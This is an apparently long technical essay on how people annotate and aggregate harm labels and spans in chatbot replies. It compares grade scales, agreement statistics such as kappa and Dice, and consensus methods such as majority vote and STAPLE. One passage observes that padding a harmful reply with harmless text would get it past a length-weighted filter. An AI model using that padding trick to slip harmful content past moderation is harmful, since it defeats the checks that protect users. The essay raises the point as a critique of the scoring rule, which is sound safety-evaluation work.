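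Clause 8's ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the grades, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. With the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, it ties with the clause that everybody graded 1. Renumbering the grades 0, 1, 3 and 10 keeps their order, but clause 8 now averages (0 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 3)/5 = 1.4 and looks worse than the other clause, which still averages 1. If the third grade counts as 1.5 instead, clause 8 averages 0.8 and looks better.

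Some evidence suggests that the gaps between harms are very unequal. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. Participants rated how upsetting a post was on a five-point scale, then said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it quickly, with no upper limit. Among Americans, the worst kind of post scored 1.88 times as high as the mildest on the five-point scale, but almost 15 times as high in money. In every country, the amounts of money grew roughly exponentially from the mildest kind of post to the worst.

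Fines are an imperfect measure of harm, partly because they also reflect how much people want to punish someone, so the survey doesn't establish the true gaps. But it shows that a five-point scale can make very different harms look similar, which is a good reason not to assume that its steps are equal. Tasawong and colleagues make this assumption when they space their classes 0.25 apart, and the Mozilla.ai library's division by 7 relies on it too.

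People may also use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an item's true severity, the severity a rater perceives, and the score the rater gives. Some raters use only the ends of a scale and others cluster around a few scores, so one person may give a 2 where another, equally concerned, gives a 1. Averaging several people's scores therefore requires that they use the scale the same way, as well as equal gaps between scores.

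A safer summary is the share of annotators at or above each grade. For clause 8, 0.6 of the annotators gave at least a 1, 0.4 gave at least a 2, and none gave a 3. For the clause that all five annotators graded 1, the shares are 1.0, 0 and 0. Renumbering the grades doesn't change these shares, and they distinguish the two clauses, which both have a median of 1. The shares still depend on annotators meaning the same thing by each grade.

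The shares also show when the order of two averages can be trusted. For clause 7 they are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, each higher than the corresponding share for clause 8, so clause 7 will have the higher average however the grades are spaced. The order of clause 8 and the clause with five 1s does depend on the spacing, because clause 8 has fewer marks but higher ones. A team can still average them if it chooses the spacing itself, for instance by deciding that one clause graded 3 is as bad as ten graded 1, but the result will then partly reflect that choice.

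### From span grades to a response grade

A reply with several graded spans often needs one overall grade, for example to decide whether to block it. Three simple rules are to take the highest grade, to add the grades, or to average them over the whole reply, weighting each span by its length and counting unmarked text as 0.

In the four replies below, all clauses are the same length and each marked clause is its own span. Every reply except the second has ten clauses.

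| Reply | Maximum | Sum | Length-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning advice with two clauses graded 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The same advice followed by 90 harmless clauses | 3 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Six mild insults, each graded 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| A dangerous recipe in four steps, each graded 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

Summing the grades gives six mild insults the same score as instructions for making a toxic gas. The sum also depends on how annotators divide the text. If two annotators both grade clauses 6 and 7 as 3, but one marks them as a single span and the other as two, their sums are 3 and 6.

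The length-weighted mean has the same problem with the insults, and a worse one with padding. Adding ninety harmless clauses reduces the grade of the toxic advice from 0.6 to 0.06, although a reader who follows the advice is in just as much danger. Someone could therefore get a harmful reply past a filter based on this rule by padding it with harmless text.

The maximum handles both of these cases, and it is the only one of the three rules that requires just the order of the grades. It fails on the recipe, whose steps look almost harmless one at a time, and gives it the same grade as the insults. It also can't distinguish one insult from fifty. If annotators link the four steps and grade them as a group, the group can get a 3, and the maximum then gives the recipe the right grade. The maximum is therefore the best default if annotators can grade groups or give the whole reply a separate grade.

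With several annotators, the reply's grade also depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose A and B each give the first step of the recipe a 3, while C, D and E each give a 3 to a different later step, and all other grades are 0. All five think the reply deserves a 3. But averaging the grades for each step first gives 6/5 = 1.2 for the first step and 0.6 for the others, so the maximum is 1.2. Taking each annotator's maximum first and then combining the five results gives 3.

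### The case for yes or no

A program must either show a reply or block it, and a safety policy is usually a line between what is allowed and what isn't. If trained annotators apply that policy directly, their yes-or-no labels record the decision the operator needs. Grades require a longer rulebook and harder judgments, and then somebody must choose a threshold, which is another chance to make a mistake. The extra detail may not improve the basic decision either. Yin and colleagues found that adding severity to their training barely changed how well their classifier detected unsafe responses. An operator with one stable policy and no interest in ranking harms may do better to spend its budget on more yes-or-no labels.

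The argument is weaker when the policy changes or when customers have different policies. Ding and colleagues give the example of adult sexual content, which X permits if users label it properly and some Reddit communities forbid. With yes-or-no labels, annotators have to relabel the data for each new threshold, whereas an operator with grades can move the threshold and recompute every label in the dataset.

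Yin and colleagues made this kind of change. In early experiments, adding level 1 responses to the unsafe class improved results on their own test but hurt results on other people's tests, perhaps because other policies treat such responses as safe. So they left level 1 out of the yes-or-no training data, which was easy because the responses already had levels.

Ding and colleagues designed their classifier for this use. It scores each text from 0 to 100, a range divided into five tiers from benign to extreme. A strict operator blocks texts that score 20 or higher, a moderate one starts at 40, and a loose one at 60.

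An operator could instead keep a yes-or-no classifier and adjust how confident it must be before it blocks something. Ding and colleagues tried this with several existing classifiers, choosing a separate confidence threshold for each policy. They measured performance by F1, the Dice score between the items a classifier flags and the items that are truly unsafe. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

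Part of that drop probably comes from the smaller share of unsafe items under the loose policy. Half of the test items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so 50% of items are unsafe under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 under both policies would have an F1 of 0.90 when 500 of 1,000 items are unsafe, but 0.82 when 250 are. The comparison with the classifier trained on graded scores is better evidence than the drop alone, because that classifier faced the same change in prevalence and its score fell less.

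A single threshold also doesn't specify how many annotators must reach it. If at least half must give a 1 or higher, both clause 8 and the clause with five 1s count as harmful. If at least a third must give a 2 or higher, only clause 8 does. An operator who keeps all the grades can choose either rule and switch later.

A threshold can only be set between existing grades. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, moving it from below moderate to above it would reclassify 72.5% of the unsafe pairs at once. Moving a threshold also can't change which harms count as worse. Jiang and colleagues found that countries placed depictions of self-injury as many as 45 places apart in a ranking of 66. An operator serving two such countries would need separate grades for each, because no threshold on a shared scale could match both rankings.

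## How far annotators agree, and why they differ

Annotators can disagree about harm because they hold different values, as people in different countries seem to. They can also disagree because one skipped a line, they ended their spans in different places, or they understood the instructions differently. Merging their annotations solves some of these problems but hides others. The usual measures of agreement don't distinguish these causes, and they can also depend on text length.

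### Agreement beyond chance

In the cleaning reply, annotators A and B both mark clauses 6 and 7, and both leave clauses 1 to 4, 9 and 10 unmarked. Only B marks clauses 5 and 8. They agree on eight of the ten clauses, so their raw agreement is 0.8. Raw agreement can be high even if annotators don't read the clauses, because two people who mark very little will both leave most clauses unmarked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

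κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator had scattered the same number of marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A marks 0.2 of the clauses and B marks 0.4. By chance, both would mark a clause 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the time. So *P*ₑ is 0.56, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

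Yang and colleagues apply kappa to medical images by treating each pixel as an item that every annotator classifies as lesion or background. They calculate kappa for each image and average the results. The same method works for the tokens or clauses of a reply, except when neither annotator marks anything. Then *P*ₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0). In a dataset with many safe replies, the average can depend heavily on whether these cases count as perfect agreement or are excluded.

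Kappa also depends on how much text both annotators leave unmarked. It would have been different if A and B had marked the same clauses but the reply had consisted only of clauses 5 to 8, or had continued for another 90 harmless clauses.

| Length of reply | Unmarked by both | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clauses | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
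| 10 clauses | 6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 100 clauses | 96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A and B disagree about the same two clauses in every row, but kappa rises from 0 to 0.66. To see why, let *a* be the number of units that both annotators mark, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them marks, and *d* the number that neither marks. For two categories, kappa is then

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*)/[(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

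As *d* grows, the terms without *d* become negligible, and kappa approaches 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is the Dice score. Wack, Dwyer and colleagues (2012) point out this limit in *Improved assessment of multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation agreement* for scans, where most of the image is background. Kappa and Dice will also be almost equal for short spans in long replies.

The Dice score leaves *d* out, so padding doesn't affect it. For two annotators, it is the same as F1. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* uses both F1 and kappa to compare experts who marked sleep spindles (short bursts of brain activity) in recordings. This task is more like marking text than outlining a tumour is, because the experts mark stretches of a one-dimensional signal.

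Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts checking health websites against a code of conduct agreed 79.6% of the time on one criterion, but kappa was −0.113. The paper attributes this to one answer being far more common than the other, and concludes that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion. With spans, though, a low kappa may reflect real disagreement. If two annotators each mark a different clause of a ten-clause reply, they agree on the other eight clauses, but kappa is −0.11. Their Dice score is 0 because they marked no clause in common.

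Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and allows for missing annotations. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs who disagree about a clause, averaged over the ten clauses. For the five annotators of the cleaning reply, it is 0.24. *D*ₑ is the share of pairs that would disagree if someone shuffled all the decisions. The annotators made 50 decisions, 16 to mark a clause and 34 not to, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 16 × 34/(50 × 49) = 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.44, or about 0.46. Fleiss' kappa, which Yang and colleagues use for groups of annotators, is 0.45.

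### Agreement on grades

Ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between 0 and 1 as much as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more, usually by squaring them. A and B differ by one grade on clause 5 and by two on clause 8, so their average squared difference over the ten clauses is (1 + 4)/10 = 0.5. Pairing each of A's grades with each of B's gives an average squared difference of 3.02, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.02 = 0.83.

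Weighted kappa with unsquared differences is 0.74, and ordinary kappa on the four grades is 0.58. All three figures describe the same twenty grades, so a kappa for graded harm means little without its weighting. Like averages, both weighted versions also depend on how the grades are numbered.

### Missed passages and moved boundaries

A and B found the same harmful passage but disagreed about its edges. If B had marked clauses 1 and 2 instead of 5 and 8, the Dice score would still be 0.67 and kappa 0.55, but B would have marked a passage that A thought harmless.

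Wack and colleagues measure these two kinds of disagreement separately. They lay two annotators' outlines over each other and look at each connected region. If only one annotator marked any part of the region, its whole area counts as detection error. If both did, the area that only one of them marked counts as outline error. With *M* for the average area that the two annotators marked,

Dice = 1 − (outline error)/(2*M*) − (detection error)/(2*M*).

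For A and B, *M* is 3 clauses, the outline error is 2 and the detection error is 0, so the score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. In the altered example, the two errors swap values and the score stays the same.

The paper tests this on brain scans of 17 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves many small lesions. Two physicians outlined a total of 1,710 connected regions, including 579 that only one of them marked. Their Dice score was higher on scans with more marked area. Detection error showed no clear relation to area, and neither did outline error as a share of *M*. With both at their averages, the formula gives a Dice score of 0.36 for the scan with the least marked area and 0.78 for the scan with the most.

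A text dataset with long harmful passages may likewise have higher Dice scores than one with isolated phrases, even if its annotators are no more careful. This makes it risky to compare Dice scores across datasets, or between text and scans.

### Borderline prompts

Agreement also depends on how hard the examples are. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students labelled difficult prompts, for which three classifiers gave an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The students chose from "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

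At least two students labelled each of 225 prompts, which gives 945 pairs of labels. In 39.5% of the pairs, both students chose "completely safe" or both chose "completely harmful". Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. The number of pairs makes the evidence look larger than it is, because six labels on one prompt give 15 pairs.

Ferrao and colleagues take the pattern as support for reducing the four labels to safe and harmful. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also neighbours, and when one student chooses the first and another the second, they disagree on safe versus harmful. Kappa for that two-way choice was 0.55. If about half the labels were harmful, the students reached opposite verdicts in roughly 22% of pairs.

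The scale also measures certainty more than severity. For example, one student gave the label "completely harmful" to a prompt that asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which is a clear but minor harm. Two students who chose neighbouring labels may therefore have thought the prompt equally bad but been unequally sure that it was harmful.

Labels with moderate agreement can still be useful for training. The students' verdicts differed from the source dataset's original labels on 27.5% of prompts. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier on the students' verdicts instead of the original labels for the same prompts, its average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

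For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited far more annotators for far fewer prompts, with 100 people each rating the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written variants of existing prompts at eleven intended levels of harm, and the team mostly chose variants from the middle of that range. The ratings varied most for prompts at intermediate to high levels. One such prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, which could come from a researcher or from someone at risk.

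People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings. Participants who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These associations were statistically significant, but together with psychological measures, the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Adding interactions between the traits raised this to 6.9%. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

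Li and colleagues argue that the design limits how much of the variation in ratings traits can explain, because most of it is between prompts. Still, traits explain so little that a team can't reliably predict someone's ratings from a demographic form. The scale had only one example at each end, so some of the remaining variation probably comes from people using the numbers differently.

Differences between groups are also hard to see in a single agreement score. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, argue that current measures are poorly suited to comparing groups and sensitive to unequal group sizes. Suppose everyone in one group calls a reply harmful and everyone in another calls it harmless. With five people in each group, 20 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, or 44%. With eight in one group and two in the other, 29 pairs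 agree, or 64%, although the two groups still disagree completely.

### Seven outlines of the same lesions

Medical experts disagree a good deal even after training. In *Objective Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* (Commowick, Istace and colleagues, 2018), seven experts outlined lesions in brain scans of 53 patients. Senior radiologists first agreed on a strategy and trained the junior experts, who had to reach 80% agreement on practice scans before starting. A version of STAPLE then merged the seven outlines.

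*Investigation of an efficient multi-modal convolutional neural network* reports Dice scores of 0.68 to 0.77 between each expert and the consensus for the 15 scans released for training. Their average scores with one another were lower, at 0.59 to 0.69, according to *A contrast-adaptive method for simultaneous whole-brain and lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*. Agreement with the consensus exaggerates how well the experts agree, because the consensus lies between their outlines and each expert's outline helped to shape it. Brain tumours are somewhat easier, and *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)* (2015) reports raters' Dice scores of 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the part of the tumour.

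One pair among the seven experts had a Dice score of 0.90, while every other pair was below 0.75. *Simultaneous lesion and brain segmentation in multiple sclerosis using deep neural networks* suggests that these two had communicated, since many of their contours are identical. Very high agreement can therefore be a sign that annotators did not work independently. In a majority vote of seven, two annotators who copy each other need only two more votes for a majority.

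For one patient, five of the seven experts marked at least one lesion. Four of them marked less than a tenth of a cubic centimetre each, and the fifth marked almost 11 cubic centimetres. They didn't agree on where the lesions were, so the consensus contained none. Some toxic news comments in the SemEval data ended up without a span in a similar way.

### Four causes

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to correct. An annotator gets tired, skips a clause or clicks the wrong box. If each of five annotators has a 10% chance of missing a harmful clause, and their slips are independent, the chance that at least three miss it is 0.9%. A majority vote therefore removes most slips, but it doesn't help when most annotators make the same mistake.

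Annotators' habits about where to draw a span's boundaries cause more regular differences. Annotator B includes the sentence that leads into the dangerous part and annotator A doesn't, and each will probably do the same in the next reply. A consensus method can produce a reasonable compromise, but its boundaries depend on who is in the group. With three annotators like B and two like A, a majority vote always includes the lead-in.

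Wack and colleagues check for such habits by taking each region that both annotators marked and dividing the difference between the two sizes by the size of the combined region. For A and B this is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If the values for many regions centre on zero, neither annotator consistently marks more than the other. If they centre above or below zero, one annotator does, and the team can agree on a rule about boundaries or correct for the habit before merging.

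Unclear guidelines lead annotators to answer different questions. If some mark a rationale for the label and others mark the smallest span that would need removing, the result of a vote may match neither. Adding annotators won't solve this, but clearer instructions can. In AIMS, the students first labelled 30 shared prompts, and the team finalised the guidelines afterwards. The team still left the students to decide what separated "uncertain" from "completely", which may account for some of the disagreement between neighbouring labels.

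Annotators with different values can disagree even when they are all careful and understand the question. One may think a joke about refugees is harmless, while another thinks it encourages contempt. A consensus method can show which view has more support, but not that the other annotators made a mistake. Recruiting fifty more annotators would make careless errors almost irrelevant, but the disagreement over values would remain, and the result would depend on whom the team recruited. Some methods keep each annotator's view instead of merging them.

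A team sees only the marks and has to infer why annotators disagree. It can ask annotators to repeat some items after a few weeks, as the radiologist in the pneumonia study did. An annotator who contradicts their own earlier mark probably slipped or was unsure. The team can also show two annotators each other's marks and ask for reasons. If one immediately withdraws a mark, it was probably a slip, and if they cite different rules, the guidelines need revising. The team should keep the original marks too, because people may give in to a confident colleague.

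### One reading or several

In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed labelling schemes hide legitimate disagreement. They recruited 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The participants rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, on five-point scales. They also left 5,372 optional written comments.

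In many of the comments, people gave reasons that the scheme had no label for. They described fear, sadness and disgust, including at images they didn't rate as harmful. Some treated a distorted face as a sign of pain and others as a technical fault. When rating harm to themselves on a scale from 0 to 4, women gave the images an average of 0.98 and men 0.77. The gap between ratings of harm to oneself and harm to others also differed between women and men, and this difference hardly changed when the team removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images.

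The comments are good evidence that people can give the same label for very different reasons, but weaker evidence of how common those reasons are, because a third of the participants left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each. Some comments also show confusion about the task rather than a difference in values. For instance, some participants judged the prompt when the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. The study is about images, and disagreements about distorted faces have no obvious counterpart in text. Wang and colleagues don't want to abolish fixed categories, which they acknowledge make labels more consistent.

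The opposing view is that annotators should all read a policy the same way. A company that forbids instructions for making toxic gas needs to know whether a reply breaks that rule, not whether its annotators approve of it. Prescriptive annotation therefore gives annotators a detailed rule to apply, while descriptive annotation asks for their own opinion. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled offensive language under prescriptive guidelines and found higher agreement between people and language models than in the original datasets, which had used descriptive instructions.

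Higher agreement shows that annotators can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. A rule that counted every swearword as harmful would probably get excellent agreement. If the labels are for enforcing a written policy, a team can treat most disagreement as error and use persistent disagreement to find unclear rules. The team needs to keep the disagreement if it is still writing the policy or wants to find out whom a reply would hurt.

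### The cost of marking

The available timings don't show how much longer it takes to mark spans than to give a verdict. The students in AIMS needed a median of 57 seconds for each prompt, with the middle half of their times between 34 and 94 seconds. That time included writing a sentence about what the user wanted, but no span marking. Ding and colleagues report 25 items an hour, or about 144 seconds each, also for labels on whole texts. A fair comparison would time the same people on the same replies with both methods, but no such measurement has turned up.

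Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate that marking toxic spans costs about three times as much as labelling whole comments, which is the best available figure. At that ratio, having five people mark the spans in one reply would cost as much as fifteen labels on whole replies. The ratio may be higher for chatbot replies, which are often much longer than news comments.

Marking a span could distress annotators more than giving a quick verdict, because they have to reread the worst part of a reply closely, but I found no study that compares the two. In AIMS, students could skip any prompt they didn't want to label, and the team removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged them. The same flag also covered nonsensical and repeated prompts, so the figure doesn't measure distress.

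## Majority vote and STAPLE: estimating the true mask and each annotator's reliability

Once five people have marked a reply, a team usually wants to combine their marks into a single mask, for instance to train a classifier. The simplest methods count the marks on each clause and apply a cut-off. STAPLE, the usual choice in medical imaging, also estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their marks accordingly. In many cases, though, it does little more than move the cut-off to a point that depends on how much unmarked background surrounds the disputed part.

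### Three cut-offs

The union of several masks contains every unit that at least one annotator marked, and the intersection contains only the units that all annotators marked. Majority vote keeps the units that more than half of them marked. In the cleaning reply, the union is clauses 3 to 8, the majority vote is clauses 6 to 8, and the intersection is clause 7.

These rules lead to very different mistakes. Suppose five annotators make independent errors, and each has a 90% chance of marking a harmful clause and a 5% chance of marking a harmless one.

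| Rule | Harmful clauses included | Harmless clauses included |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 99.999% | 23% |
| Majority vote | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Intersection | 59% | Almost none |

Hiring more annotators makes the union and the intersection worse. With twenty people of the same quality, the union would include 64% of the harmless clauses, and the intersection would include only 12% of the harmful ones.

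In *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023) prove that the majority vote is the mask with the fewest total differences from the annotators' masks. In the cleaning reply, the majority-vote mask (clauses 6 to 8) differs from the five annotators' masks in seven places in total. Dropping clause 8 or adding clause 5 raises the total to eight.

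They also describe the weaknesses of majority voting. An even number of annotators can tie. The vote at each voxel ignores its neighbours, so the result may have ragged edges or stray voxels. A careless annotator counts as much as a careful one, which is the problem STAPLE is meant to solve.

### A hidden mask and two numbers per annotator

Warfield, Zou and Wells proposed the method in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (2004), mainly as a way to check segmentation software when there is no correct answer to compare it with. They had published the core of the method two years earlier in *Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm*, where they treated a program that outlines brain tumours as one more annotator alongside three experts. The program's estimated sensitivity was 0.91, compared with 0.90 for one expert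 and above 0.99 for the other two.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene described a model of the same form in 1979 for cases in which several clinicians assess the same patients; in STAPLE, voxels take the place of patients.

STAPLE assumes an unobserved true mask. Annotator *k* has a sensitivity *p*ₖ, the probability of marking a unit that belongs to the true mask, and a specificity *q*ₖ, the probability of leaving a unit outside it unmarked. Both are constant across the image, so the model cannot represent an annotator who is careful at the top of a scan and careless at the bottom.

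The model also assumes that annotators are independent given the truth. If a clause is truly harmful, knowing that A marked it shouldn't make it more likely that B did. The assumption fails when annotators copy one another or share a misconception. STAPLE would count the two multiple sclerosis experts as separate pieces of evidence even though many of their contours are identical.

### The two steps

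If a team knew the true mask, it could calculate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity by counting. If it instead knew those numbers, it could calculate how likely each unit is to belong to the true mask. STAPLE starts with a guess at either the mask or the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, then alternates between the two calculations until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. The E-step estimates the mask, and the M-step estimates sensitivity and specificity.

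The E-step calculates *W*ᵢ, the probability that unit *i* belongs to the true mask:

*W*ᵢ = *w* × *a*ᵢ / [*w* × *a*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) × *b*ᵢ]

Here *w* is the prior, the probability that a unit belongs to the mask before anyone looks at the marks. The other two terms measure how well each possible truth explains the marks:

- *a*ᵢ assumes that the unit is harmful. It multiplies *p*ₖ for every annotator who marked the unit and 1 − *p*ₖ for every annotator who didn't.
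- *b*ᵢ assumes that the unit is harmless. It multiplies 1 − *q*ₖ for every annotator who marked the unit and *q*ₖ for every annotator who didn't.

The M-step then updates the annotators' numbers, counting each unit as partly harmful and partly harmless:

*p*ₖ = (sum of *W*ᵢ over the units that *k* marked) / (sum of *W*ᵢ over all units)

*q*ₖ = (sum of 1 − *W*ᵢ over the units that *k* left unmarked) / (sum of 1 − *W*ᵢ over all units)

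If every *W*ᵢ were 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary definitions of sensitivity and specificity. At the end, the software usually keeps the units whose *W*ᵢ is above 0.5.

Taking logarithms turns the E-step into a weighted vote:

ln[*W*ᵢ/(1 − *W*ᵢ)] = ln[*w*/(1 − *w*)] + Σ ln[*p*ₖ/(1 − *q*ₖ)] + Σ ln[(1 − *p*ₖ)/*q*ₖ]

The first sum covers the annotators who marked the unit and the second covers those who didn't. A mark normally adds to the total and an omission subtracts from it. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, and the same for all annotators, a mark would add exactly as much as an omission subtracts. With a prior of 0.5, the result would then be a majority vote.

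The 2004 paper also has an optional spatial smoothing prior that makes a unit more likely to belong to the mask if its neighbours do. In its simplest form, it adds *β* × (neighbours in the mask − neighbours outside it) to the log-odds above, where *β* sets the strength. A stray voxel with no neighbours in the mask then needs stronger votes to stay in it. Because the prior makes the units depend on one another, the software has to solve for the whole mask at once. Hamzaoui and colleagues note that the most widely used versions of STAPLE omit it.

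### One round on the cleaning reply

The calculation can start from the vote shares, which add up to 3.2 over ten clauses. An obvious prior is their mean, 3.2/10 = 0.32, which stays fixed throughout.

The first M-step uses the vote shares as the *W*ᵢ, which add up to 3.2 over all ten clauses. Annotator A marked clauses 6 and 7, whose shares add up to 1.8, so A's sensitivity is 1.8/3.2 = 0.56. The harmless shares, 1 − *W*ᵢ, add up to 6.8, and A's marks cover 0.2 of that, so A's specificity is 6.6/6.8 = 0.97.

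| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight of a mark | Weight of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.97 | 2.95 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.60 | −1.89 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.14 | −1.29 |
| D | 0.31 | 1.00 | ∞ | −0.37 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.89 | −∞ |

Annotator A marks sparingly, and a mark from A counts more than three times as much as one from E. A's omissions count for little because A misses a lot.

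The weights are infinite because there are so few clauses. E marked everything that anyone else marked, so E's estimated sensitivity is exactly 1, and no clause that E left out can enter the mask. D marked only a clause that everyone marked, so any clause D marks is certain to be in the mask. If a team reused these estimates on another reply, and D marked a clause that E left out, both *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ would be 0 and the formula would be undefined.

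B, C and E marked clause 8, and A and D didn't. With these numbers, *a* is 0.197 and *b* is 0.0062, so

*W* = 0.32 × 0.197 / (0.32 × 0.197 + 0.68 × 0.0062) = 0.94.

For clause 5, which only B and E marked, *a* is 0.066 and *b* is 0.064. These marks are about equally likely whether or not the clause is harmful, so *W* stays close to the prior, at 0.33. The first round raises clause 8 from 0.6 to 0.94 and lowers clause 5 from 0.4 to 0.33. Later rounds continue in the same direction, and clause 5 falls to 0.07 by the fifth round. The final mask is clauses 6 to 8, the same as the majority vote.

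In the final reliability estimates, C gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 1 because C's mask matches the consensus exactly, while A's sensitivity is 0.67. But if only clauses 6 and 7 are harmful, as in the earlier calculations of sensitivity, only A labeled every clause correctly. STAPLE can measure only how well an annotator fits the pattern of the group, so it will underestimate the reliability of a lone expert who is right about something that everyone else gets wrong.

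### Ninety more harmless clauses

Now suppose the reply has another 90 clauses and no annotator marks any of them. The evidence about clause 5 hasn't changed, so the decision about it shouldn't change either. The vote shares still add up to 3.2, but the prior is now 3.2/100 = 0.032.

| Clauses | Marked by | Vote share | *W* after one round, 10 clauses | *W* after one round, 100 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
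| 3 and 4 | E | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | B, E | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 6 | A, B, C, E | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | All five | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | B, C, E | 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

All other clauses have a *W* of 0 in both versions. Clause 5, which two of five annotators marked, now has a 0.86 probability of being harmful, which rises to 1 after further rounds.

The padding has this effect because each annotator correctly left 90 more clauses unmarked, which raises E's specificity from 0.59 to 0.97 and B's from 0.82 to 0.99. A mark from someone who almost never marks harmless text is strong evidence. The weight of every finite mark in the table rises by ln(96.8/6.8) = 2.66, where 96.8 and 6.8 are the harmless totals of the long reply and the short one. The lower prior subtracts 2.66 once per clause, so a clause with one mark gains nothing overall, but a clause with two marks gains 2.66.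 The weights of omissions hardly change, because they depend mainly on sensitivity.

Hamzaoui and colleagues derive the general rule. If the prior is the average vote share, then as the background grows without limit, every unit with at least two marks ends up in the mask, however many annotators there are. If the prior stays at 0.5, nothing offsets the extra weight of the first mark, and the mask becomes the union. The cleaning reply doesn't need to be very long for this to matter. These are the masks once the rounds have settled:

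| Length of reply | Prior is the average vote share | Prior is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clauses | Clauses 6 to 8 | Clauses 5 to 8 |
| 100 clauses | Clauses 5 to 8 | Clauses 3 to 8 |

So the same fifty decisions about the first ten clauses give three different masks, depending on a software setting and on text that nobody marked. The reliability estimates also change. In the 100-clause version with the average vote share as the prior, STAPLE rates B as the perfect annotator instead of C.

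A stricter final cut-off doesn't solve this, because the probability for clause 5 in the long reply approaches 1 as the rounds continue. It would pass the cut-off used by Wahid, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites*, which merged outlines from 221 participants and kept only voxels with a probability of at least 0.95. It would also pass the cut-off of 0.999 described in *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients*.

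### Why STAPLE becomes a cut-off

A plain cut-off on the vote share would also give every mask in the last table. This is partly because the example is built so that each annotator's marks include all the marks of anyone who marked less. A clause with more marks therefore always has at least as strong a case for inclusion, and reliability can't change the order of the clauses. *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (Van Leemput and Sabuncu, 2014) shows that something similar happens in general when there are many annotators or a large background they agree on.

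STAPLE estimates a single best value for each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, then calculates the mask from those values. Van Leemput and Sabuncu instead average over all possible values. This average has an exact formula that depends only on how many units each annotator marked inside and outside a proposed mask. They can therefore calculate how probable a whole mask is without first estimating the annotators' reliability.

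Next, suppose the labels of all units except one are settled. The odds that the remaining unit is harmful are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each annotator. If annotator *k* marked the unit, the ratio's numerator is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of other harmful units and *n* is how many of them *k* marked. The denominator is the same fraction computed for the harmless units. If *k* didn't mark the unit, both fractions count unmarked units instead. Taking logarithms again gives a weighted vote.

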